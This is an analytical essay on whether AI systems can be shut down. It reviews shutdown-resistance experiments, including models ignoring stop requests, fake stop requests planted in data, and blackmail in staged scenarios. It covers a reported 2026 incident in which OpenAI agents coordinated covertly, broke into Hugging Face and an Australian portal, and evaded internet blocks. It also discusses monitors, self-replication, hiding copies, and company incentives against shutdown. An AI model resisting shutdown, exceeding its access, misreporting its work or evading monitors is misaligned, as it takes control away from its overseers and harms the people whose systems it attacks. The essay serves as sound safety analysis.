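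With the signature check available, models failed to stop in 0.8 per cent of responses on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3 per cent on all three. The table gives the Terminal-Bench results and those from smaller runs without the signature check. For the last column, the researchers hid a fake stop request in the data the model was reading, so stopping was a mistake.

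| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Stopped for a fake request, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Taken alone, Fable 5's 23 per cent could be misread as stubbornness, but the model almost never fell for a fake request and always stopped when it could check the sender. Gemini 3.1 Pro looks obedient without a signature check, but it would also obey most strangers who managed to slip a message into its files. An operator needs a model that obeys genuine requests and ignores fake ones, and no model did both well without the check.

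Doubt about the sender doesn't explain all the failures. On SWE-chat, about 61 per cent of them, or roughly 180 of 21,000 responses, came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some of these were probably slips, because in 18.5 per cent of the SWE-chat failures the model agreed to stop and then chose the option to postpone. In about a quarter of the SWE-chat failures, the model put the task first. Kimi K3 treated a warning that its budget was nearly spent as a reason to hurry, writing "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In another case it confirmed the request but postponed the shutdown because its finished work was "unsubmitted".

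The older finding that has held up best is that models keep working after someone tells them to stop, particularly if the request is vague about its source or priority. Resistance rates still vary enormously with instructions and set-up. Rates of around 90 per cent have not reappeared in these newer models, but ShutdownMod doesn't repeat Palisade's test. Its models only had to answer a request, whereas Palisade's had access to a shutdown mechanism, so a low rate for Grok 4.6 doesn't prove that xAI has fixed what Schlatter and colleagues saw in Grok 4.

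### Four explanations

Researchers have offered four main explanations for why models resist, and each predicts that resistance will disappear under different conditions.

| Explanation | Resistance should disappear when | What the experiments found |
|---|---|---|
| A drive to survive | The shutdown no longer threatens the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini accepted being wiped; Opus 4 usually blackmailed Kyle over replacement alone |
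| Finishing the assigned task | The task is over or cancelled | Full compliance once the maths was done; in *ShutdownMod*, cancelling the task gave the lowest rates on all three sources |
| Confusion over instructions | The instructions say what takes priority | Resistance fell to between 0 and 2 per cent in o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4; Opus 4 still blackmailed Kyle in 37 per cent of runs after a direct ban |
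| Role-play, or treating the shutdown as a puzzle | The situation looks real | Gemini 2.5 Pro often suspected a puzzle; Opus 4 misbehaved more when it wrote that the situation was real |

In ordinary work, the best-supported explanation for resistance is that models are trying to finish the task. The cancellation message in *ShutdownMod* told the model that its changes would not be used, which removed the reason to complete them, and the models then mostly stopped. This explanation is weak for Opus 4, which had been given no goal to protect. The remaining explanations are that it had some preference for continuing or that it was largely playing along with a dramatic story.

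One experiment could separate the explanations fairly cleanly. While an agent is halfway through repairing some software, its operator tells it either that another system will finish the repair and this model will then be permanently deleted, or that the repair is cancelled but the model will stay in service. A model that resists only the first message behaves as if its own survival matters, while one that resists only the second behaves as if the task matters. Both messages should state that stopping takes priority over everything else, so that confusion can't explain a refusal, and both should arrive in the middle of recorded real work. Anthropic's test with a replacement that shared the model's goals comes close to the first message, but its scenario also included an affair, a deadline and an unreachable board.

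Realism is hard to achieve even with real conversations. Biyani and colleagues asked two other AI models to estimate how likely each record was to be a test. The average for SWE-chat rose from 0.43 before the stop request to 0.79 after it, so the request made the records look more like tests. However, genuine records of AI use in their reference collection scored 0.81, so the judges tended to rate real use as a test too.

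In all these experiments, the models were pursuing goals that people had just given them, so the results don't show how a model would behave if training had left it with a lasting aim that its developers didn't intend. Biyani and colleagues suggest testing models that researchers have deliberately trained to have bad aims.

### From maths problems to catastrophe

Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, and he expects some future ones to do so unless developers intervene. But he gives four reasons not to conclude from Palisade's study that they would resist when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe.

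- The models' task could not have caused a catastrophe, or any significant harm.
- It was one study of one task.
- Most of the trouble came from Grok 4, which already had a poor reputation for safety, and the results for the other twelve models could be read as evidence against widespread resistance.
- Rajamanoharan and Nanda made the resistance disappear by explaining how to comply, and it stayed away when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them.

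The first reason is still the strongest. A model's continuing to repair software after a request to stop is very little evidence of whether it would keep going while people were dying. Anthropic did test a version in which Kyle is trapped in a server room and the AI can cancel the call for help, and most of the ten models it reported on did so at least half the time. That is serious harm, but to one man in a story that Anthropic called extremely contrived. It falls well short of a catastrophe that would ruin the AI's own goals along with everyone else's.

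The other three reasons have weakened or were never as strong. Several teams have now found some form of resistance with different tasks and models. o3 and GPT-5 are weak evidence against the problem, since both resisted in about nine trials in ten until they were told not to. Clearer instructions also work best for dangers that people have foreseen. Thorstad's practical advice, to make shutdown requests clear and give reasons for them, takes little effort and seems worth following whatever one thinks about extinction.

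*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on the control of AI agents, notes that such experiments show these behaviours are possible, not that they are common. It also points out that a model only produces output, which becomes an action when the program running the model carries it out. In Palisade's experiment, that program let the model act on the machine that held the shutdown mechanism. An operator who keeps the mechanism out of the model's reach can end the program whatever the model outputs, and none of these experiments tested a model against a person who cut the power. But the operator still has to decide to stop the program. Biyani and colleagues note that an agent that talked its operator out of ever sending a stop request would score as fully compliant in their test.

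## Could people find and stop every running copy?

Stopping one program is not enough if the fault is in the model's weights. To stop every copy, people need to know where each one is running and either control those computers or persuade whoever does.

### How a company runs a model for its customers

A company that sells access to a model loads the weights onto many servers, and a program sends each customer's request to a server that has room for it. The company spreads the servers over several data centres so that a power failure in one city doesn't cut off every customer. It also uses software that keeps the number of running copies constant. If an engineer has set the number at 500 and 20 copies crash, the software starts 20 more, normally without anyone's approval. It responds to a pulled power cable in the same way, by starting replacements on other servers.

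Customers use the model through the company's website or app, or write software that sends it requests through an application programming interface (API). Some developers also let a large cloud company run the model in its own data centres and sell access to it. The developer's researchers run test versions. Training also produces saved versions called checkpoints, and somebody could start up any of them.

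Other developers publish the weights, which makes the model "open-weight". Anyone can download the file and run the model with no connection to the developer. The developer can take down the download page, but it can't recall the copies people already have.

*Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, a late 2023 blog post from Second Thoughts, describes a hypothetical OpenAI engineer who discovers that GPT-4 is secretly preparing to copy itself across the internet. The engineer would have to turn off ChatGPT and several separate APIs, which might mean dozens of systems in data centres around the world. Microsoft ran its own GPT-4 APIs, so it would have to act too. Both companies probably had further instances in experimental services, and perhaps nobody had a full list of those.

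Even careful people may miss something when there are dozens of systems. If there are 40, and engineers have a 99 per cent chance of finding and stopping each one, their chance of stopping all 40 at the first attempt is 0.99 to the power of 40, or about 67 per cent. They can search again, which helps a great deal if the copy they missed isn't doing anything in the meantime.

### Stopping one model completely

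A developer that wanted to stop one of its commercial models everywhere would have to do roughly the following:

1. Decide which versions count, including those that customers or staff have adjusted with extra training.
2. Stop accepting requests on every website, app and API.
3. Set the software that replaces crashed instances to keep none running, then end the instances in each data centre.
4. Get every partner company to do the same.
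5. Find and stop the internal tests, experiments and training runs.
6. Look for what the model's agents have left on other machines, such as accounts, scheduled programs or copied passwords.
7. Lock away the weights and their backups, so that nobody starts the model again.

An engineer in a hurry might begin with the last step, which would prevent new instances from starting. Instances already running would continue, because they hold the weights in memory. None of the steps is difficult for a company that has rehearsed them, but most depend on accurate records of what is running and where, which busy research groups don't always keep.

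Microsoft once failed to keep a much simpler system off. Its experimental chatbot Tay talked to people on Twitter in March 2016, and users quickly learned how to make it produce offensive messages. Microsoft switched it off 16 hours after releasing it. About a week later, on 30 March, Microsoft accidentally put it back online during testing. Second Thoughts recounts that Tay, which had more than 200,000 followers, posted some messages about drugs and then got stuck in a loop, telling itself several times a second to take a rest. Microsoft soon took it offline again.

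Tay came back online because someone ran a test, even though it could not restart itself and nobody at Microsoft was trying to bring it back. The second shutdown was quick and the harm was trivial, so the episode is no evidence that chatbots are hard to stop. It does suggest that a company that wants a model to stay off should put the files where testers cannot reach them, rather than rely on everyone knowing that it was shut down.

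### OpenAI stops a model, July 2026

OpenAI had to do a far more serious shutdown after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It had been testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, and the agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to solve the test. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. No customers used this model and OpenAI controlled the computers it ran on, so it should have been about as easy to stop as a very capable model can be.

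According to OpenAI's August technical report, an alert on 19 July led the company to the test, and it began ending the runs. On 20 July it blocked the test altogether. In the first hours of that day, its staff also ended six programs that the agents had set up on OpenAI's servers, removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, and closed 311 places where the agents had been exchanging messages. They wiped the machines they knew the agents had compromised and began rebuilding the whole group of servers.

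By 23 July staff had reported that everything using this family of models was shut down, and OpenAI had locked the weights. Yet on 25 July OpenAI stopped "all training and inference" (that is, all use) of the model and others derived from it, which suggests something had still been running. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, it found one more checkpoint from the same family, with little traffic, and shut that down too.

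OpenAI then moved the checkpoints into restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations. Two and a half years earlier, Second Thoughts had warned of this kind of uncatalogued internal copy at the company. A checkpoint with little traffic is easy to overlook, though it is also less likely than a busy one to do harm.

The case also supports the objectors. The agents were running commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, but the model directing them was running on OpenAI's, so OpenAI could stop them all without finding each server they had reached. Papernot's method of denying an agent computing power worked as he described, once the operator knew which agents to deny.

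### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI took much longer to recognize the problem than to start responding to it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) starts its timeline on 12 May, when one agent left a message for others in a place where agents weren't supposed to communicate. An agent gained unintended internet access on 26 May, and around then an internal team saw some of this activity. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team removed the access it knew about, which also wiped the messages, and the tests resumed. By 8 July agents had regained internet access and rebuilt their message board.

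Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 AI agents, each supposedly alone in its own closed environment, used a message board to help each other cheat. Of these, 700 took part in a break-in at Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. These figures come from Greenblatt (2026), which summarises an independent investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, it said it had detected the attack earlier that week and that an autonomous AI agent system had carried it out from end to end. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI didn't find evidence that its agents might be responsible until 20 July, twelve days after they had regained internet access and a week after the attack ended.

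Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) attributes the delay to several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage didn't know about the message board or what it meant. This was a failure to pass on information, and it didn't require the agents to hide.

OpenAI also said that the monitoring system it now uses, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It was not using that kind of monitoring during these tests. The claim probably overstates the system's ability a little, because OpenAI improved the monitor's ability to spot this type of behaviour after studying the incident. The company has since told staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.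 It eventually wants severe alerts to shut systems down automatically.

A break-in at an Australian government website took longer to come to light. In June 2026, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service refused access to an OpenAI agent that was researching health spending. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*, the agent worked around the restriction, opened public and non-public files, and wrote files onto an internal server. The portal mainly holds statistics, and neither the government nor OpenAI has found evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

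OpenAI learned of this in August, during a wider review of its agents' activity prompted partly by the Hugging Face incident. It told the Australian authorities on 10 September through a general inbox, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*. Services Australia, which runs the portal, passed the matter to the country's cybersecurity centre five days later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) has since reported emails and texts that show delays in Canberra as well.

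| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents broke in | 11–13 July | June |
| OpenAI learned of it | 20 July | August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Who found it first | Hugging Face | Apparently OpenAI |

The agent in Australia had presumably finished its task long before August, leaving nothing to switch off. Investigators still had its files to examine, and by late September they were also checking its contacts with other government sites. OpenAI might not have found the break-in if Hugging Face hadn't caught the agents in July.

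These are two incidents at one company, and both became public because somebody investigated. Nobody knows how many similar cases went unnoticed, or how many attempts OpenAI and others stopped early. The incidents matter to the off-switch objection because OpenAI missed both break-ins even though everything the agents did took place on its own systems or passed through its own network. A government searching for an AI on strangers' computers would have less information.

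People might not know what they were looking for. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which people playing senior American officials responded to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who or what was behind the attack emerged as a key need. In July Hugging Face knew that an AI system had attacked it, but the two companies still had to compare credentials and account names before they could be fairly sure whose system it was.

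### From one room to everywhere

According to NDTV's explainer, Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, sorts AI systems into three levels. He thinks an emergency shutdown is "theoretically and practically possible" for a centralised system that its operator fully controls. The other two levels cover AI programs with permission to act on other software, files, machines or whole systems, and he expects stopping all of these to be much harder. The table uses slightly different categories, based on who has to act.

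| Where the model runs or acts | Who has to act | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| On one operator's isolated system | One person on the site | Very little |
| In a service across several data centres and partner clouds | The developer and each partner | Someone misses a copy or restarts one |
| Through agents with permissions on other people's systems | The developer, and the owner of each affected system | The agents stop, but what they changed remains |
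| On computers outside the developer's control | Everyone who has a copy | Nobody knows how many copies there are |

Most commercial AI now falls in the middle two rows. An air-gapped laboratory machine is in the first row, as is the computer most people picture when they talk about pulling the plug. Open-weight models are in the last row from the day they are published, and a closed model would join them if somebody stole its weights or the model copied them out itself.

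A system can also become harder to stop without moving down the table. OpenAI's research model had, to some degree, three of the six properties listed by the forum author who visited the Foreign Office in 2023: speed, going unnoticed and redundancy. Its agents broke into Hugging Face three days after regaining internet access. About 1,200 of them ran in separate environments, so stopping any one would have made little difference. But nothing depended on the model, and OpenAI could turn it off without cutting off any customers.

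The author saw no clear remedy for redundancy. People can try to stop a spreading system by protecting or removing whatever it needs to grow. Often they have to wait until it runs out of resources, as with some wildfires, or learn to live with it, as with endemic diseases. These comparisons are too pessimistic for a large AI model, which can't spread to just any computer.

### Switching off the world

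Vermeer thinks a local cutoff is probably trivial. He told Hall that other security tools can also contain a system as long as defenders know where it is running, but that doing any of this on a global scale would be "an almost impossible thing to do".

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) asked what the United States could do alone, at short notice, about an AI that had spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe. He considered a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown and AI tools that would fight the rogue AI.

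**Nuclear pulse.** A nuclear warhead that explodes in space sends out an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. The pulse peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, which would produce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, enough to ruin many small components. But a building with metal walls and no windows cuts the field to a tenth, and large computing sites may be among the better-shielded buildings.

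Each explosion also gives more than three-quarters of the pulse's peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take about 150 explosions (15 million ÷ 100,000), with gaps between them to let the atmosphere recover. The contiguous United States alone would need 50 to 100. To other nuclear powers, this would look like the start of a nuclear war. The pulses would also wreck power grids that people may need more than the AI does.

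**Internet shutdown.** This would aim to stop the AI from spreading and its copies from working together. Vermeer looked at three ways of doing it:

- The biggest network companies, which connect all the others, could stop directing traffic. Washington would need control of nearly all of them at the same moment, and most are probably foreign.
- The government could take over the root servers of the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run them, nine with headquarters in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer thought this more feasible. But many other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
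- People could physically disconnect the places where networks meet. There are more than 1,500 of these by one count, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain.

Even shutting down the internet would leave every existing copy running where it was. People would then have to find the copies without the internet, while banks, emergency services and traffic control struggled to operate.

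**AI tools.** Defenders could release a program that spreads from computer to computer and uses up the processing power the rogue AI needs. They could also use what Vermeer calls hunter/killer AI to track the rogue AI down and delete it. Both kinds of program would have to be good at breaking into computers. Tight restrictions might cause a program to lose to an unrestricted opponent, but without them it might become a threat itself. The defenders would have one advantage, because they could give their program whole data centres while the rogue AI had to find machines where it could. Vermeer thought these tools were more likely to work than the other options, but highly speculative.

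He concluded that none of the three would be reliable. He recommended that governments coordinate their plans before a crisis and, above all, prevent one. He says his estimates are rough, but the obstacles don't depend on exact numbers. Using explosions would not be much more attractive if it took 40 instead of 150.

The study is weaker as an answer to the ordinary off-switch objection. Vermeer deliberately left out cutting the power to data centres, which he wrote would probably be better than a nuclear pulse whenever people can identify specific targets. He also left out anything that needs long negotiations with other countries. Several of his doubts depend on the AI being clever enough to find another route through the network. This is the Cleverness reply again, though here the AI at least has some means of acting.

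He also assumed that the AI could survive without human maintainers. Today's data centres need people to supply electricity, replace broken parts and keep the cooling running. An AI that still depended on people would be harmed by the collapse of the systems it had spread through, and people would have months rather than hours to deprive it of machines.

### What a hidden copy would need

People who doubt that unplugging would work often compare AI to computer viruses, which have outlived many attempts to wipe them out. The objectors have a good answer, which is that a large model is too big to be hidden on millions of household computers as a virus can be. A typical virus takes up a few megabytes at most, while the weights of DeepSeek-R1, a large open-weight model from 2025, take up about 400 gigabytes in a compressed form. Downloading them over a home connection of 100 megabits per second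 takes about nine hours, and the model is far too big for an ordinary laptop to run.

Training the most capable models and serving them to millions of people takes data centres that use as much power as a town, and nobody can hide one for long. If an AI needs that much computing power to be dangerous, people will know where to find it and which power lines to cut.

A single copy needs much less. Four hundred gigabytes fit into the memory of one server with eight high-end chips, which draws about as much power as an electric shower. Companies rent out servers like this by the hour. Copying the file between two data centres takes a little over five minutes on a link of 10 gigabits per second. The size of the big data centres therefore protects people less from an AI that only has to keep a few copies running until people stop looking than from one that needs scale to do harm.

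Those few copies would still have to pay for their servers or steal them, and that leaves traces. In a short story at the end of the Second Thoughts post, an AI agent makes an unexpectedly large profit for a customer and secretly spends part of it on thousands of extra instances. The customer doesn't notice because it has received all the money it expected. The developer finds out when somebody comes across the servers. The engineers try to shut everything down but forget a test copy of the shared database, and the agent escapes through it. Real cloud companies send bills and watch for unusual use, and an AI would have to keep getting past both to stay hidden.

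The UK's AI Security Institute has tested models in controlled settings on the tasks that copying themselves would involve. In staged experiments by Potter's team, some models copied another model's weights to a different server. Results like these can show that a model is able to do a task, but not that it could keep a copy running while a cloud company's staff were trying to find it.

The July incident is newer and involved real systems and real defenders. It provides a good deal of evidence about hacking and coordination but less about self-replication, because the agents were trying to cheat on a test and their model kept running at OpenAI. It also weakens the assumption that skills models show in a test environment will stay there. An AI that could break into dozens of another company's servers would have somewhere to put a copy of itself, if it had the weights and a reason to move them.

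If some copies did get out and each made one new copy a week, their number would double every week, so people would have to remove more than half of them each week to make the total fall. If finding a suitable server and moving the files unnoticed took a month, people would have a month to remove the same share. Making suitable servers harder to get would therefore give them more time. Governments could keep records of where high-end chips go, for example, and Nitzberg has suggested chips that stop working without a regular permission signal.

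Thousands of people may lawfully hold copies of an open-weight model and not want to give them up, even if the model has never escaped or persuaded anybody. If someone discovers a dangerous fault in it a year after publication, the developer can release a corrected version and ask people to use it, and cloud companies can refuse to host the old one, but the old file will still work on any machine large enough to run it.

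## Would the people in charge choose to switch it off?

When OpenAI stopped its research model in July 2026, no customers lost access, because only OpenAI staff had used the model. Stopping a product that people pay for and rely on is a harder decision. Michael Vermeer of RAND told Hall that the incentives are "just not aligned to use" a kill switch, since a shutdown hurts a company's operations and competitive position.

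### The price of a week

A company that stops its AI system loses revenue immediately, and some of its customers may switch to a competitor permanently. The harm it avoids might never have happened, and most of it would have fallen on people outside the company. So stopping the system can leave the company worse off even if it was right about the danger.

An illustrative calculation shows how far a company's interest in stopping a model can differ from society's. In May 2026 Anthropic said its revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year, so halting all its sales for a week would forgo about $0.9 billion (47 × 7 ÷ 365). The other figures here are invented. Suppose an alarm suggests that a model may cause a disaster within the week, and that a stop would certainly prevent it. If the company would bear $5 billion of the harm, in lawsuits, fines and lost business, it gains from stopping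 only when the chance of disaster is above 18 per cent (0.9 ÷ 5). If the disaster would cost society $500 billion in total, society gains from a stop whenever the chance is above 0.18 per cent. Between those two figures, carrying on is better on average for the company but worse for society.

The thresholds move a long way when the assumptions change:

| Who decides, and what they count | Cost of stopping | Harm avoided | Stop if the chance is above |
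|---|---|---|---|
| Company, one-week stop | $0.9 billion | $5 billion | 18% |
| Company, one-day stop | $0.13 billion | $5 billion | 2.6% |
| Society, counting only the company's lost sales | $0.9 billion | $500 billion | 0.18% |
| Society, counting $9 billion of customers' losses as well | $9.9 billion | $500 billion | 2% |
| The company's owners, if a disaster would halve its value | $0.9 billion | $480 billion | 0.19% |
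| The same owners, if the stop also costs 5% of its value | $49 billion | $480 billion | 10% |

Customers also lose money in a shutdown, so even a public authority that weighed everyone's interests would ignore some alarms, and a few of those would be real.

The owners of a very valuable company have far more than $5 billion at stake. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May. If a disaster would halve that value, the owners' threshold is nearly as low as society's. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, relies on a similar idea when he argues that market incentives and legal liability are the best safeguards, as NDTV reported. But the threshold also depends heavily on how investors treat a company that stops. If they expect a rival to take the lead during the stop and mark the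 company down by 5 per cent, the threshold rises back to about 10 per cent.

A company can also put off the shutdown for a day while it looks for better evidence. One more day of sales is worth about $0.13 billion, so with $5 billion at stake, the company gains by waiting as long as the chance of disaster that day is below 2.6 per cent. If the chance is 2 per cent every day, the company has a reason to wait each time, and after ten days the chance that the disaster has happened is about 18 per cent (1 − 0.98¹⁰). The expected loss to society over those ten days is about $90 billion. On the same numbers, a brief halt for checks is much easier to justify than an indefinite one.

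### The board that fired Sam Altman

Steve Newman, who wrote the Second Thoughts post, reached a pessimistic view in 2023 after the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nobody was trying to stop an AI in that case, but Newman treated the firing as the equivalent of pressing a big red button. It worked at first, but other people pressured the board into reversing its decision, and Altman was back within days.

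He expected much the same to happen with a misbehaving AI. People who run a system have routines for keeping it going, so they know the reasons to continue well and easily discount a sudden, unfamiliar reason to stop. They can always find a sensible reason to wait, such as the next engineering analysis, until they have to decide in a hurry. NASA's leaders launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 despite explicit warnings about the cold, and everyone aboard died. The mayor of New Orleans resisted calls for a mandatory evacuation until the day before Hurricane Katrina arrived, and more than 70,000 people were unable to leave.

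If a shutdown prevents a disaster, there is also no disaster to show that it was needed. Newman noted that if NASA had postponed the Challenger launch, no explosion would have proved the worried engineers right. The people who would lose from a shutdown, meanwhile, know who they are. Senior OpenAI employees were about to receive multi-million-dollar payouts from a share sale that reportedly valued the company at $86 billion, and Altman's departure would have stopped the sale. By contrast, an AI shutdown would benefit everyone on Earth by sparing each person an unknown chance of an unknown disaster.

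In Newman's story of the agent that secretly buys itself servers, the engineers recommend a shutdown once they suspect how many it has bought. The board agrees that the matter is serious, but thousands of businesses depend on the product, so it asks for 24 more hours of investigation. By then the agent has noticed that some of its servers are gone and has begun to hide.

A commenter on the post argued that Newman had the OpenAI affair backwards. People supported the board at first because they assumed Altman had done something bad, the commenter wrote, and turned against it only when it became clear that there was "no actual reason". On this view, switching off an AI would work as long as those who did it had a reason. Newman's own account supports much of this. He thought the most likely explanation was that three directors had decided they could not govern Altman, and he quoted the journalist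 Ezra Klein, who was convinced that the dispute was not about safety. The directors acted quickly and in secret because they feared losing a fourth vote, and they never gave a compelling explanation.

The OpenAI board probably did weaken its position by not explaining why it fired Sam Altman. Directors who could have shown that he had stolen money would surely have faced less opposition, and a shutdown backed by plain public evidence should also fare better. But an AI's operators may have only a monitoring alert and a rough probability, and publishing the details might reveal a security hole to attackers. A company that told its customers it had cut them off because of a 3 per cent chance of something it couldn't describe would be in a similar position to the board's.

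### Customers who want it back

Software, like Altman, can have supporters who want it back. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, an older model, from ChatGPT. Users protested, some because they had become attached to the older model's manner, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. The forum author who visited the Foreign Office had expected this kind of opposition.

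OpenAI had removed GPT-4o to simplify its product, so users had no warning of danger to weigh against their attachment to the model. In an emergency, the company would presumably have resisted the protests for longer. It finally retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, so the protests only delayed the removal. Still, the episode shows that a company may quickly reverse a withdrawal when the only people who speak up are those who lost something.

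People's dependence on AI is a larger obstacle to a shutdown than their affection for it. In the explainer that NDTV carried, Papernot worried that such a shutdown would also stop legitimate uses, called its costs "enormous", and expected the problem to get worse as institutions and businesses automate more with AI. In the worked example, the $9 billion of customers' losses would therefore grow every year, and a shutdown that was clearly worthwhile in 2026 might not be in 2030.

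Those losses grow faster when customers can't easily switch to another system. A firm that can send its requests to another company's model within the hour loses little when the first one stops, but a hospital that has rebuilt its appointments system around a single model may lose a lot. Newman suggested warning customers not to run critical systems on advanced AI, since any such AI might be shut down, and keeping the economy from relying too heavily on one design. Both measures would reduce the losses from a shutdown, but companies selling AI have little reason to give customers that warning.

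### Seven stops in 2026

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* expresses doubt that companies will turn off what brings in their revenue. In 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or held back a surprising number of things.

| What stopped | Who decided | What customers lost | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release of Anthropic's Mythos | Anthropic | A product they had not yet had | February to June |
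| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, already on sale | US government | Both models, but no other Anthropic model | About 18 days from 12 June |
| Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's next models | OpenAI | Nothing directly | Two weeks, reported in August |
| Anthropic's riskier training environments | Anthropic | Nothing directly | Several weeks, reported at the end of August |
| Training and internal tool use of OpenAI's most capable models | OpenAI | Nothing directly | 11 days from 20 September |
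| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | A product they had not yet had | For good, but a successor came out seven weeks later |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | Anthropic | Nothing yet | At least six weeks, November to January |

Companies are more likely to announce a stop than an alarm they decided to ignore, so we can't tell from the list how often they carried on. It does show that they sometimes stop. The companies' own decisions all concerned training or products they had not yet fully released.

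### Pausing the laboratory

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and an automatic signal rewards good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the company's largest planned run was still on hold. The company had also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed each use to decide whether it could safely resume. The new security rules had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and the monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored.

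Fortune (2026) reported that work on products for customers continued. Experts told the magazine that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the hack probably cost $4 million to $15 million. Even the higher figure is a sixtieth of the $0.9 billion in the worked example. The delay to OpenAI's research must have cost more, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

The September pause went further. After an agent in a training run got round OpenAI's block on internet access, the company stopped that run and then all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes its decision never to resume training that model, even though the reward signal had correctly penalised the behaviour. Abandoning a partly trained frontier model is expensive, and OpenAI did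 so voluntarily.

The first step went less well. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, which left staff confused about whether to end it. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. If this was one of the most severe alerts, that was five times as long as OpenAI's new 30-minute rule allowed. The staff had no customers to disappoint, so the delay was probably due to ordinary confusion rather than the money at stake.

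OpenAI resumed training and internal use of the models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, OpenAI had its own agents attack its research environments. They found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some link to the outside, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, and the company decided to train its frontier models with no internet access. The pause led to a real change, but OpenAI decided when to end it, and the public heard about the resumption three weeks later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research, which had found other flaws in a separate review, had not verified that OpenAI had fixed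 them.

Controls that follow a stop may also loosen with time. On another occasion, OpenAI returned a model to limited use among its staff after a pause, with new controls. It told IT Brief New Zealand that the first version of these controls was intentionally conservative, and that it had since tuned them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. This may be good engineering, since people tend to work around controls that interrupt them for no reason, but strict rules also become lax through changes like this.

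### Holding back a launch

OpenAI gave up a product it could have sold when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It was dissatisfied with how well the model stayed within its authorised scope and how it told users about the work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). No outside body had ordered OpenAI to withhold the model, and the company was competing with Anthropic for the same business customers.

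GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, goes through OpenAI's safety report on the model. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, on most tests of whether it behaves as intended. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

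OpenAI compared the new model with GPT-6 Astra, not with the shelved GPT-6.1, so it may well be a clear improvement on GPT-6.1. But leaving out obstacles looks like a fault in how a model tells users about its work, which was one of the two reasons OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. Either the remaining fault was milder or OpenAI had lowered its standard, and outsiders can't tell which. A company also loses much less by holding back a launch when a replacement is seven weeks away.

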